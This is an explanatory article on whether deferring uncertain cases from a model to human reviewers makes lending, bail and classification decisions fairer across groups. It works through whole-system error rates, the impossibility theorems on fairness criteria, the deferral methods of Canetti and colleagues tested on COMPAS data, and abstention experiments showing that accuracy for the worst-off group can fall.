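# Deferring hard cases to humans: does it make AI decisions fairer or move the unfairness?

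## What deferral is and how to count its effect on groups

Deferral is an arrangement in which an automated model decides some cases and passes the others to a person to decide. Engineers propose or build such systems for lending, medical diagnosis, fraud detection and content moderation. The usual motive is accuracy. A model tends to make more mistakes where it is unsure, so a person who checks only the unsure cases can catch a large share of the errors for a small share of the work. The other motive is fairness. Models often err more on some groups than on others, and if the extra errors are among the uncertain cases, a human might remove them. Whether that happens depends on how the human decides those cases, and it is easy to leave those decisions out when measuring the effect on groups.

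### From a score to a decision

Suppose a lender's model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. With a single threshold, everyone above it gets a loan, but deferral needs two thresholds. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe the simplest form of the rule: a score below the lower threshold produces an automatic no, a score at or above the upper threshold produces an automatic yes, and anything in between goes to a human reviewer. With thresholds at 0.2 and 0.8, an applicant who scores 0.9 gets the loan, one who scores 0.1 does not, and one who scores 0.6 goes to a loan officer. The first two are *retained cases*, which the model decides itself, and the third is a *deferred case*. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model retains, overall or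 within a group. If the model retains 700 of 1,000 applications from women, its coverage for women is 70% and its deferral rate is 30%.

Two thresholds on the score can be equivalent to a single threshold on confidence. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measure confidence in a yes-or-no prediction as half the logarithm of the odds that the prediction is right, based on the model's score. Confidence is zero at a score of 0.5, 0.2 at a score of 0.6, and 1.1 at scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 on the score correspond to a minimum confidence of about 0.7.

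If the scores are accurate, the model is most likely to err in the middle of the range, which is a good reason to send those cases to humans. When it must answer at a score of *p*, it errs with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller, and this probability peaks at 0.5. Muric and Minton show that a fixed number of reviews therefore improves accuracy most near 0.5. But their derivation assumes that the reviewers never make mistakes, and a fairness argument needs to account for those mistakes.

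The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) uses something close to this design for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page describes a scoring algorithm that returns one of two results. "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, with some exceptions. "Refer" means that a human underwriter must assess it. The algorithm never refuses a loan, and lenders may not accept or deny one on the score alone. Any wrongful refusal therefore occurs in the human part of the process, and an audit of only the automated part would miss it.

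### What happens after the model declines to decide

*Abstention*, or rejection, is a model's refusal to decide a case, whatever happens to the case next. Deferral is narrower because a human then has to decide the case. In the ranking and recommendation systems that *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) covers, an abstention often triggers an automated default and no person looks at the case. In their survey of the field, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (2025), Ruggieri and Pugnana warn that people whose cases a model rejects may face a delayed decision or none at all. If a mortgage application sits in a queue until the house has gone to another buyer, the model has abstained but not deferred, because nobody decided the application.

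*Learning to defer* is a way of choosing which cases to pass to a human. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to pass on a case when the human is likely to do better on it, not merely when the model is unsure. If loan officers misjudge self-employed applicants even more often than the model does, the model should keep those applications even when it is unsure. They made a similar argument about fairness, that a less biased model should defer a group's cases less often when the human's decisions are biased against that group.

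Designs also differ in what the human sees. In the strict form of deferral, the human decides alone. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs in which a human makes every final decision, normally with the model's prediction on the screen. One design withholds predictions that are too uncertain, and the other shows them with a yellow warning flag. With withholding, some loan applicants get a decision informed by the model, while others get the unaided judgment of whichever officer picks up the file. With flagging, the officer sees a prediction for every applicant, but may follow a doubtful one anyway or take the flag as a reason to overrule a prediction that favoured the applicant.

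How often humans err on a fixed set of cases depends on what information they see. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies a design where the human always decides and the system chooses only when to reveal extra information, such as a model's prediction. It defines two risks of human error for each case, one without the information and one with it. The difference between them is the value of showing the information, which can be negative. Researchers therefore cannot use an error rate measured with the prediction visible as the error rate of an officer who works without it.

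### Counting errors within a group

In a constructed example, 100 people from one group apply for loans, and 80 of them would repay. A "positive" prediction means the applicant is predicted to repay, and the lender grants a loan to everyone who receives one. It grants 75 loans, 70 to people who repay and 5 to people who default. Of the 25 people it refuses, 10 would have repaid and 15 would not.

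| Measure | What it is a share of | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | People in the group who truly have the predicted property | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | True negatives that the system wrongly labels positive | 5 of 20 = 25% |
| False negative rate | True positives that the system wrongly labels negative | 10 of 80 = 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value | Positive predictions that are right | 70 of 75 = 93% |
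| Negative predictive value | Negative predictions that are right | 15 of 25 = 60% |

Which error causes harm depends on the setting. In lending, a false negative costs a creditworthy person a loan. In a bail system, where a positive is a prediction of re-arrest, a false positive can keep in jail someone who would not have been arrested again. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, add that the measures suit different points of view. False positive and false negative rates group people by how they would actually turn out, which is closer to an applicant's view. Predictive values group people by the decision they received, which is all the lender knows at the time.

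The main fairness criteria compare these quantities across groups. *Equalised odds* requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so a second group of applicants would also need rates of 25% and 12.5%. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive decisions, so the lender would have to approve 75% of the second group too, whatever its base rate. *Calibration* requires scores to match actual repayment rates, so 90% of the people who receive a score of 0.9 should repay, and this can be checked separately within each group. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general meet all of these criteria together.

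### The whole-system error rate

Every measure in the table can describe the model's retained cases, or it can describe everybody. For a person who applies for a loan, only the version that covers everybody matters, because from the applicant's side a wrong refusal is the same refusal whoever made it. The *whole-system error rate* of a group is its error rate over all cases, whether the model or a human decided them. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, write the expected loss of a deferring system as a sum of the model's loss where it decides and the human's loss where the human decides. Applied to one group, with *d* as that group's deferral rate, the sum becomes:

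**whole-system error = (1 − *d*) × (model error on retained cases) + *d* × (human error on deferred cases)**

The same formula works for one kind of error at a time. For a false negative rate, it covers only the people who would repay, and *d* is the deferral rate among them.

In a second constructed example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. Without deferral, the model makes errors on 100 people in A and 200 in B. With deferral, it passes 100 people from A to humans, including 40 it would have got wrong, and 300 from B, including 130 it would have got wrong. That leaves 60 errors among the 900 cases it keeps in A and 70 among the 700 it keeps in B.

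| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, everyone | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Model with deferral, retained cases only | 6.7% | 10% | 3.3 points |
| Whole system, humans err on 20% of A's deferred cases and 40% of B's | 8% | 19% | 11 points |
| Whole system, humans err on 20% of deferred cases in both groups | 8% | 13% | 5 points |

An auditor who looks only at the model's own decisions sees the gap fall by two thirds. But if the human reviewers do worse on group B, the gap across all decisions has grown slightly, even though both groups are better off than under the model alone.

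Deferral changes a group's error rate by *d* × (human error − model error), with both errors measured on the group's deferred cases. In A, the reviewers err on 20% of those cases and the model would have erred on 40%, so deferral lowers the group's error rate by 2 points. In B, the reviewers err on 40% and the model would have erred on 43%, so deferral lowers the error rate by only 1 point, even though the model defers three times as many people. To keep the gap from widening, B's reviewers must err on at most 110 of their 300 cases, about 37%. To close it completely while A's reviewers still err on 20%, they must err on at most 10 of the 300.

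Even perfect reviewers would leave error rates of 6% in A and 7% in B, because nobody reviews the model's confident mistakes. All of this uses the model alone as the baseline, but a court where judges used to decide every bail case would want to compare the new process with the old one.

### What the example leaves open

The result turned on whom the model passed on, how well humans treated those people, and which cases the audit counted.

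A single threshold that ignores group membership can easily lead the model to defer 10% of A and 30% of B. Sargeant and colleagues point to lending data in which past discrimination or thin representation leaves some applicants with noisy or incomplete credit histories, making predictions about them less certain. Poor calibration within a group, a correctable modelling fault, can add to this. By the formula, the deferral rate multiplies the difference between human and model, so a high rate helps a group if its reviewers do better than the model and hurts it if they do worse.

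The human error rate is the number designers most often assume. Humans may have information the model lacks, and they may also be biased or inconsistent; Madras and colleagues allow for both in their set-up. The rate can also change with the deferral rule, because reviewers' accuracy depends partly on the mix of cases they receive, as *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found in a user study. An error rate measured by testing loan officers on a random sample of files may therefore be wrong for the files the model defers to them.

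The standard metrics for models that abstain, including the group accuracy that Jones and colleagues define, cover only retained cases. They give a reasonable description of the model, but correspond to the second row of the table. In medical imaging, the established fairness benchmarks leave out deferral and human–AI collaboration, according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026). Palomba and colleagues call the effect of deferral on a system's accuracy "still an overlooked area" of evaluation. They show that if the system logs what the model would have predicted on deferred cases, an evaluator can compare human and model case by case. Otherwise, the evaluator can compare them only near the threshold, using cases that just missed deferral and cases that just qualified for it.

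Some errors are never observed. Mitchell and colleagues call this problem *selective labels*. A lender learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan, and a person in detention cannot be re-arrested. If a loan officer turned down every deferred applicant from group B, the lender would never find out which of them would have repaid, so it would record no mistakes. The human error term in the formula would therefore be missing for the people with the most reason to complain.

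### A smaller gap and fewer errors are different goals

In the example, deferring to the worse reviewers lowers group B's error rate from 20% to 19% but widens the gap between the groups from 10 points to 11. It is correct to call this a failure when judging by the gap, or a small improvement when judging by how many people in B get a wrong decision.

A gap can also close because the better-off group does worse. In the better outcome, the error rates were 8% in A and 13% in B. If careless reviewers who err on 70 of their 100 cases replaced A's reviewers, A's error rate would rise to 13%, closing the gap without helping anyone in B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down* and argue that many fairness methods do it because they measure fairness only as a difference between groups. How a gap narrows also varies with the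 kind of data. For fairness methods that do not involve deferral, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) contrasts its results with earlier findings on images and text, where the methods typically made performance worse for both groups. On tabular data such as loan records, it found that eight methods lowered the rate of positive decisions for the privileged group and raised it for the other.

One alternative is to make the highest group error rate as low as possible. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) compares this minimax solution with one that forces all groups to have equal error rates, and finds that the equal-error solution is never better for any group. One way to reach equal error rates is to start from the minimax solution and deliberately add errors to the groups that are doing better. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to set a minimum level of performance that every group must reach.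 A lender that capped errors at 15% for each group would accept the system with even-handed reviewers, which has error rates of 8% and 13%. It would reject both the model alone and the system whose reviewers err on 40% of B's deferred cases, however small the gap between groups looked among the cases the model kept.

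## Proofs about conflicting fairness criteria

An error cap like the lender's 15% treats false positives and false negatives alike. Someone who cares about each kind of error separately might want every group to have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and equally reliable predictions. When base rates differ between groups, no decision rule that makes mistakes can meet all three criteria. Deferral can equalise all three measures among the cases the model retains. It does this by selecting which cases to retain, which moves the difference between the groups into the deferred cases.

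### Why equal predictive values mean unequal error rates

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people with no new recorded offence, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of the people marked as high risk in each group went on to reoffend. ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates and Northpointe's comparison of positive predictive values were both accurate.

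Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. Write *p* for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for its positive predictive value. Then:

**FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

The identity follows from counting positive labels. In a group of *N* people, the rule labels *pN*(1 − FNR) people positive correctly and (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR people positive wrongly. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong to correct positive labels is (1 − PPV)/PPV, and solving for the false positive rate gives the identity. In the earlier table of lending measures, the base rate was 80%, the PPV was 70/75 and the false negative rate was 12.5%, so the false positive rate must be 4 × 1/14 × 0.875, or 25%. The identity holds for any yes-or-no decision, whether a model, a judge or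 both together made it.

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. (The exception is a rule with no false positives, but its negative predictive values will still differ unless it also has no false negatives.) In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, so the first factor is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal PPVs and false negative rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

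Criminal history explains only some of the gap in the actual data. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. She also calculated that if judges gave every high-risk defendant the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum, the average sentences of non-reoffenders in the two groups would differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum. For example, with a 20-percentage-point gap, a minimum of zero and a maximum of ten months, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate would get two extra months on average.

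The base rates in this argument come from records, which can differ from actual behaviour. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the recorded base rates are distorted, and so is every other measure in the identity.

A designer who accepts the identity has to let at least one of the measures differ between groups. Chouldechova shows that if black defendants had to have the same PPV as white defendants (0.591) and the same false positive rate, their false negative rate would rise to about 70%. She suggests that letting PPV differ may sometimes be better, since even a difference of 0.05 allows a wide range of error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice on how the scores will be used. Equal false negative rates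 may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while equal false positive rates matter more for detention. A doctor who applies one threshold to everyone needs calibrated scores.

### The same conflict in scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that fairness criteria conflict even when risk scores are not converted into yes-or-no decisions. The paper considers three criteria. Scores must be calibrated within each group, people whose actual outcome is negative must have the same average score in every group, and so must people whose actual outcome is positive. All three can hold together only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

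In a constructed example that illustrates the proof, a tool gives every defendant a score of 0.2 or 0.8, and both scores are calibrated in both groups. Each group has 1,000 people. Group 1 has 500 people at each score, and Group 2 has 800 at 0.2 and 200 at 0.8. The base rates are therefore 50% and 32%.

With calibrated scores, the scores in a group add up to the number of true positives in it. If true negatives average *x* and true positives average *y*, a group with base rate *p* must satisfy (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. For the two groups this gives:

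- Group 1: 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5
- Group 2: 0.68*x* + 0.32*y* = 0.32

The two balance conditions require the same *x* and *y* to satisfy both equations. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means every true negative scores 0 and every true positive scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many other pairs would work. In the example, true negatives average 0.32 in group 1 and 0.24 in group 2, while true positives average 0.68 and 0.50.

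Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They add that the same criticism applies to scores from "a system of human decision-makers", which matters for any plan to avoid the conflict by handing cases to people. Later work has found many more incompatible combinations of criteria, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, so a system that passed every test in this section could still be unfair by another.

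These proofs take base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets people choose whether to comply with a rule, depending partly on how the system rewards them. The system then affects base rates, and error rates and positive predictive values can both be equal across groups. But if complying is generally harder for one group, both can be equal only when the decision carries higher stakes for that group, which is itself unequal treatment.

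### Two thresholds can equalise the predictive values

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) connect the conflict between fairness criteria to deferral in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*. They study how to turn calibrated scores into yes-or-no decisions. Their proofs allow the model to send some cases to another process, "hopefully higher quality, even if more expensive", but the paper does not model how that process decides.

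With calibrated scores, a group's PPV is the average score of the people in it whom the model labels positive. A single threshold for all groups therefore tends to give a higher PPV to the group with more people at the very top of the score range. Separate thresholds can equalize PPV, because raising a group's threshold raises its PPV. But this also changes the group's negative predictive value (NPV), since the people who fall below the new threshold join the predicted negatives. So one threshold per group is not enough, in general, to equalize both PPV and NPV across groups.

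With two thresholds per group, the upper one sets the PPV, the lower one sets the NPV, and the model defers anyone in between. Canetti and colleagues prove that thresholds that equalize both values across groups always exist when the same scores occur in every group, although the model may have to decide at random for people exactly at a threshold. They first choose upper thresholds that match the groups' PPVs, then lower thresholds that match their NPVs. If a group's two thresholds cross, they move them apart, which can only raise that group's predictive values. They then move the other groups' thresholds outwards to match, deferring more people.

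The error rates on retained cases generally still differ between groups. Chouldechova's identity implies that they can match only if the retained cases have the same base rate in each group. Canetti and colleagues give an example where two thresholds equalise all four measures, but the groups in it have equal base rates from the start. They report finding no such example with unequal base rates.

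A decision-maker can also often match both predictive values across groups without deferring anyone. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, do this with a different, partly random rule for each group. A lender could decide some applications by score and the rest by a lottery with the same approval rate. The more it relies on the lottery, the closer the repayment rates of approved and refused applicants become, so it can use the lottery more in one group until that group's rates match the other's. This fails if the groups have no achievable pair of predictive values in common, for instance if the highest score in one group is below the base rate of the other. Failure becomes more likely as the number of groups grows.

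In a test on FICO credit scores, with repayment as the positive outcome, the most accurate rule had PPVs of 0.91 for white and 0.79 for black applicants, and NPVs of 0.80 and 0.87. The method's rule gave both groups a PPV of 0.91 and an NPV of 0.77, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. Raising the PPV that far for black applicants means approving fewer of them, and a larger share of those refused would have repaid. The method can minimize the difference in error rates between groups but can't eliminate it.

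### Random deferral can equalise all four measures

Canetti and colleagues' second method equalises both predictive values and both error rates across groups on the retained cases. It defers people at random, with a probability that depends on their score and group, so that the retained people in every group have the same distribution of scores.

Let *P*(*s*) be the share of a group with score *s*, and *T*(*s*) the share that should have that score among the people the model retains. The target *T* is the same for every group and may include only scores that occur in all of them. If *d* is the group's deferral rate, Theorem 4.1 in the paper sets the probability of deferring someone with score *s* at:

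**Q(*s*) = 1 − (1 − *d*) × *T*(*s*) / *P*(*s*)**

The model retains a share 1 − Q(*s*) of the people at each score. Multiplying this share by *P*(*s*) gives (1 − *d*) × *T*(*s*), the fraction of the whole group that is retained and has score *s*. A share *T*(*s*) of the retained people therefore have score *s*, as intended. Q(*s*) is a probability and cannot be negative, which limits how many people the model can retain. The paper sets 1 − *d* to the smallest value of *P*(*s*)/*T*(*s*) across the scores, the highest coverage this limit allows. The model then defers nobody at the score where the group is scarcest relative to the target.

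The scores stay calibrated because the people deferred to a human are chosen at random from those with the same group and score. Among people in one group with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% of those who are not deferred are still actually positive. Each score therefore means the same thing in both groups, and after deferral each score is equally common in both. Any rule that treats equal scores equally will then produce the same mix of right and wrong decisions in each group.

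In the two-score example, suppose the model labels everyone at 0.8 positive. Both predictive values are already 0.8 in both groups. The error rates are not equal:

- In group 1, 100 of the 500 true negatives score 0.8, for a false positive rate of 20%, and 100 of the 500 true positives score 0.2, for a false negative rate of 20%.
- In group 2, 40 of the 680 true negatives score 0.8, for a false positive rate of 5.9%, and 160 of the 320 true positives score 0.2, for a false negative rate of 50%.

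The overall error rate is 20% in both groups, so an audit of that figure alone would find nothing wrong.

The groups match if five sevenths of the retained people in each have a score of 0.2 and two sevenths have a score of 0.8. For group 1, *P*/*T* is 0.7 at the low score and 1.75 at the high score, so the model can retain 70% of the group. The formula then gives a deferral probability of zero for low scorers and 60% for high scorers. The model can also retain 70% of group 2, but there it defers 37.5% of low scorers and no high scorers. It defers 300 people from each group, but those from group 1 are all high scorers and those from group 2 are all low scorers.

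The remaining cases are the same in both groups. Each group has 500 people with a score of 0.2, of whom 100 are actually positive, and 200 people with a score of 0.8, of whom 160 are. Both predictive values are still 0.8. In each group, the false positive rate is 40 out of 440, or 9.1%, and the false negative rate is 100 out of 260, or 38.5%.

This is consistent with the impossibility proofs. The retained cases have a base rate of 37% in each group, so they fall under Kleinberg and colleagues' exception for equal base rates. Among the deferred cases, 240 of 300 people in group 1 are actually positive, compared with 60 of 300 in group 2. The gap between the groups' base rates is therefore 18 points in the whole population, zero among the retained cases and 60 points among the deferred ones.

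### What the reviewers would have to do

Suppose the human reviewers follow the scores. They label all 300 deferred people from group 1 positive, adding 60 false positives, and all 300 from group 2 negative, adding 60 false negatives. Across all cases, the error rates are then the same as before deferral. The false positive rate is 20% for group 1 and 5.9% for group 2, and the false negative rate is 20% for group 1 and 50% for group 2. An audit of only the model's own decisions would still find all four measures equal across the groups.

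Canetti and colleagues write that the impossibility results still apply to the overall process, and that equal measures on the retained cases guarantee nothing about it. They suggest that one might consider the whole process "procedurally fair" if the later decision never errs, but this would not make the statistics equal. With error-free reviewers in the example, the two groups would have false positive rates of 8% and 5.9%, false negative rates of 20% and 31.3%, PPVs of 91% and 85%, and NPVs of 82% and 86%. All four measures differ because the model's own mistakes remain, and they are spread over different numbers of true positives and true negatives in the two groups.

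The reviewers could then equalize the error rates only by deliberately getting cases wrong, for example by wrongly clearing about 56 people in group 1 and wrongly flagging about 14 in group 2. This would be levelling down, and the predictive values would still be unequal.

Accurate reviewers can still reduce the conflict, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a way to calculate by how much. It shows that, for any yes-or-no rule, a weighted sum of the gaps between groups in predictive values and error rates equals the product of two quantities. The first is how unevenly the groups are represented among people whose true outcomes are positive and those whose true outcomes are negative, which deferral cannot change. The second is a mean squared error, which measures how uncertain a person's true outcome remains once the decision is known.

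This result covers any yes-or-no rule, including the combined decisions of a model and its reviewers. In the example, the mean squared error of the model alone is 0.16. Reviewers who follow the scores leave it unchanged, while error-free reviewers reduce it to 0.12, which lowers the total by a quarter. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, so a small total does not guarantee small gaps. Changing who decides which cases cannot lower the total unless the reviewers make the combined decisions more informative.

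The conflict can be milder in practice than the theorems suggest. According to Elzayn and Goldin's summary, Bell and colleagues (2023) found that several criteria can hold at once if one tolerates small violations, and that this becomes easier as models improve. A reviewer with useful information that the model lacks could help in the same way.

### How to count a deferred case

Canetti and colleagues compare several ways to handle deferred cases when calculating a model's error rate. Their *conditional* false positive rate leaves out deferred people and is the share of the remaining actual negatives that the model labels positive. The *unconditional* false positive rate divides the same mistakes by all actual negatives, including the deferred ones, so it counts each deferred negative as a correct decision. They also mention the reverse, which counts only the negatives the model correctly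 identifies as successes and therefore treats each deferred negative as a failure.

A model's conditional and unconditional false positive rates can differ greatly. Suppose a model labels half of all true negatives positive. If it labels the other half negative, its conditional rate, which counts only the cases it decides, is 50%. If it defers the other half, the conditional rate is 100%, because it mislabeled every true negative it decided. The unconditional rate, which also counts deferred cases, is 50% either way.

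In the two-score example, the method of counting even determines which group appears to be worse off:

| How the deferred cases count | False positive rate, group 1 | False positive rate, group 2 | False negative rate, group 1 | False negative rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out (conditional) | 9.1% | 9.1% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| As correct (unconditional) | 8% | 5.9% | 20% | 31.3% |
| As failures | 20% | 41.2% | 68% | 50% |
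| As decided by reviewers who follow the scores | 20% | 5.9% | 20% | 50% |

If a positive label means detention, group 1 has the higher rate of wrongful detention when deferrals count as correct. When deferrals count as failures, group 2 has a much higher rate than group 1, because the model sent 240 of group 2's actual negatives to a human instead of clearing them.

Each method involves a value judgement. The unconditional rate suits a doctor who responds to a deferral by ordering a more accurate test, since few of those patients will end up with a wrong diagnosis. Counting deferrals as failures makes more sense when the wait itself does harm, as when a defendant stays in jail until the next hearing. The conditional rate leaves open whether a deferral is good or bad for the person, and Canetti and colleagues point out that this is also a value judgement. The conditional rate is reasonable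 for describing the model, but the rate that matters to a defendant is still the whole-system rate, which the last row gives for one kind of reviewer.

### The test on COMPAS scores

Canetti and colleagues tried both methods on the Broward County data, using 5,278 defendants, of whom 3,175 were black and 2,103 were white. White defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end, while black defendants' scores were spread more evenly. To equalise all four measures, the researchers tried three targets for the retained scores:

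| Whom the model defers | Deferral rate within the group | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Only black defendants | 60% | about 36% |
| Only white defendants | 67% | about 25% |
| Equal shares of both groups | 24.5% of each | about 25% |

(These are the paper's figures. A 67% deferral rate among 2,103 people is nearer 27% of the total.)

Deferring people from only one group takes so many deferrals because the score at which that group is relatively scarcest limits how many of its members the model can keep at every other score. By the formula, a 60% deferral rate means that at some score black defendants were only 40% as common, relative to the size of their group, as white defendants. The model had to defer enough black defendants at the other scores to bring them down to the same ratio. The 24.5% in the last row is the share of each group's score distribution that does not overlap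 with the other's, and Chouldechova had reported the same figure.

Under all three targets, the deferrals fell largely on the lowest and highest scores, where the model was relatively confident. The method left most of the hard cases, those with uncertain middle scores, to the model and would have used reviewers' time on people whose scores were unusually common in their group. The test included no reviewers, so it did not measure the combined error rates of the model and reviewers.

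The researchers acknowledge that deferring confident cases may seem counterproductive, but they argue that if a score is far more common in one group than in another, the tool may be biased, and another decision process could check for that. Human review is a sensible way to check if the reviewers have independent evidence, but it achieves little if the score is their main evidence. The researchers also suggest designing scores whose distributions already match across groups near 0 and 1, so that the method would mostly defer uncertain cases.

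Their two-threshold method deferred the middle scores, which covered 20% of black defendants and 9% of white defendants. It brought the two groups' PPVs to 0.682 and 0.677 and their NPVs to 0.699 and 0.684. But the resulting rule was much stricter on black defendants. They had more high scores, so their PPV tended to be higher at any shared threshold, and lowering it to the white defendants' level meant labelling black defendants high risk at lower scores. Benger and Ligett found the same pattern without deferral. Their most accurate rule with equal predictive values on COMPAS data labelled every black defendant with a score of 5 or more as high risk. For white defendants the rule was partly random, and the nearest non-random threshold was 6.

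## Tests of ordinary deferral on datasets

Ordinary deferral uses one confidence threshold for everyone, whereas Canetti and colleagues' methods take a person's group into account when choosing whom to defer. Researchers usually test ordinary deferral on a dataset with known answers and score only the retained cases. Nobody decides the deferred cases, so these are tests of abstention and leave out the human error rate.

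### Accuracy for the worst group can fall

In 2020, Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets that each contain a misleading cue. In one of them, CelebA, the model must classify photographs of celebrities by whether the person has blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in these photographs, so a model can score well by relying partly on gender instead of hair color. Such a model tends to misclassify blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

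| Dataset | What the model predicts | Misleading cue | Accuracy of the worst group as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Whether a person is blond | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird | Water or land in the background | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray | A support device such as a chest drain | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
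| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | A mention of Christianity | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| MultiNLI | How one sentence relates logically to another | Negation words | Rises, but more slowly than for other groups |

On MultiNLI, when the model answered half of the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have thought abstention was working well, because the average rose on all five datasets.

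Each group in these tests combines a true answer with a cue, for example patients who have fluid around the lung but no support device. These patients matter most to a doctor because they may not have been treated yet. Everyone in a group has the same true answer, so the group's accuracy is one minus an error rate, which for these patients is the false negative rate among people without a device. The results are therefore better evidence about equalised odds than about measures such as overall accuracy for men and for women.

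### Why confident errors stay

Jones and colleagues explain the results with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. An error that the model makes with a confidence of 2 has a margin of −2. If the threshold is 1, the model abstains on everything with a margin between −1 and 1 and keeps the cases at both ends. For a threshold *τ*, this gives:

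**accuracy on retained cases = P(margin ≥ *τ*) / [P(margin ≥ *τ*) + P(margin ≤ −*τ*)]**

Raising the confidence threshold removes the cases where the model is least confident. If most of a group's errors are low-confidence, they are removed first and accuracy for that group improves. But if the model has learned a misleading cue, it makes many of the group's errors with high confidence, and abstention does not remove them.

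In a constructed example, three groups have normally distributed margins with different averages and a standard deviation of 1. The model abstains when its confidence is below 1, a level that corresponds to a probability of 88%.

| | Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Accuracy on retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Group 2 | 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
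| Group 3 | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Group 2 gains less than group 1, as on MultiNLI. Group 3 loses, as on CelebA, because the model's confident predictions about that group are wrong more often than right.

Jones and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Their theorem requires a group's margins to be symmetric around their average, and the logarithm of the margins' cumulative distribution to be concave below that average (*left-log-concavity*). Normal distributions and symmetric mixtures of two normal distributions meet both conditions. Raising the threshold then steadily raises the group's accuracy if it was at least 50% without abstention, and steadily lowers it otherwise. The result also allows some skew, provided it is toward higher margins for groups that start at 50% or above and toward lower margins for the rest. The theorem does not cover the worst groups in Waterbirds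 and CheXpert-device, which started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors. Their accuracy rose at first and then fell.

### Comparison with even-handed abstention

A gap might widen only because some groups had more errors to begin with. To check this, Jones and colleagues compare each model with a *group-agnostic reference*. At each threshold, the reference has as many right and wrong answers as the real model, but the right ones are drawn at random from all the answers the model would get right if it never abstained, and the wrong ones from all those it would get wrong. The reference can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing which answers are wrong, but it shows what abstention would do if it removed the same share of errors from every group.

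Under the reference, the ratio of wrong to right answers shrinks by the same factor in every group. On MultiNLI, this ratio shrank by a factor of 5.7 for the next-worst group but only 1.6 for the worst. On all five datasets, the real models did substantially worse on the worst group than the reference did.

Matching the reference is hard when a model is less accurate for one group before it defers any cases. Suppose accuracy is above 50% both in the worst group and in the rest of the population. Jones and colleagues prove that the worst group can then do as well as under the reference at every threshold only if it has at least as many cases near zero confidence per error as the rest of the population. In the constructed example, the model errs 2.5 times as often on group 2 as on group 1, but group 2 has only 1.6 times as many cases near zero confidence. If these were the only two groups,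 group 2 would therefore fall behind the reference at some threshold.

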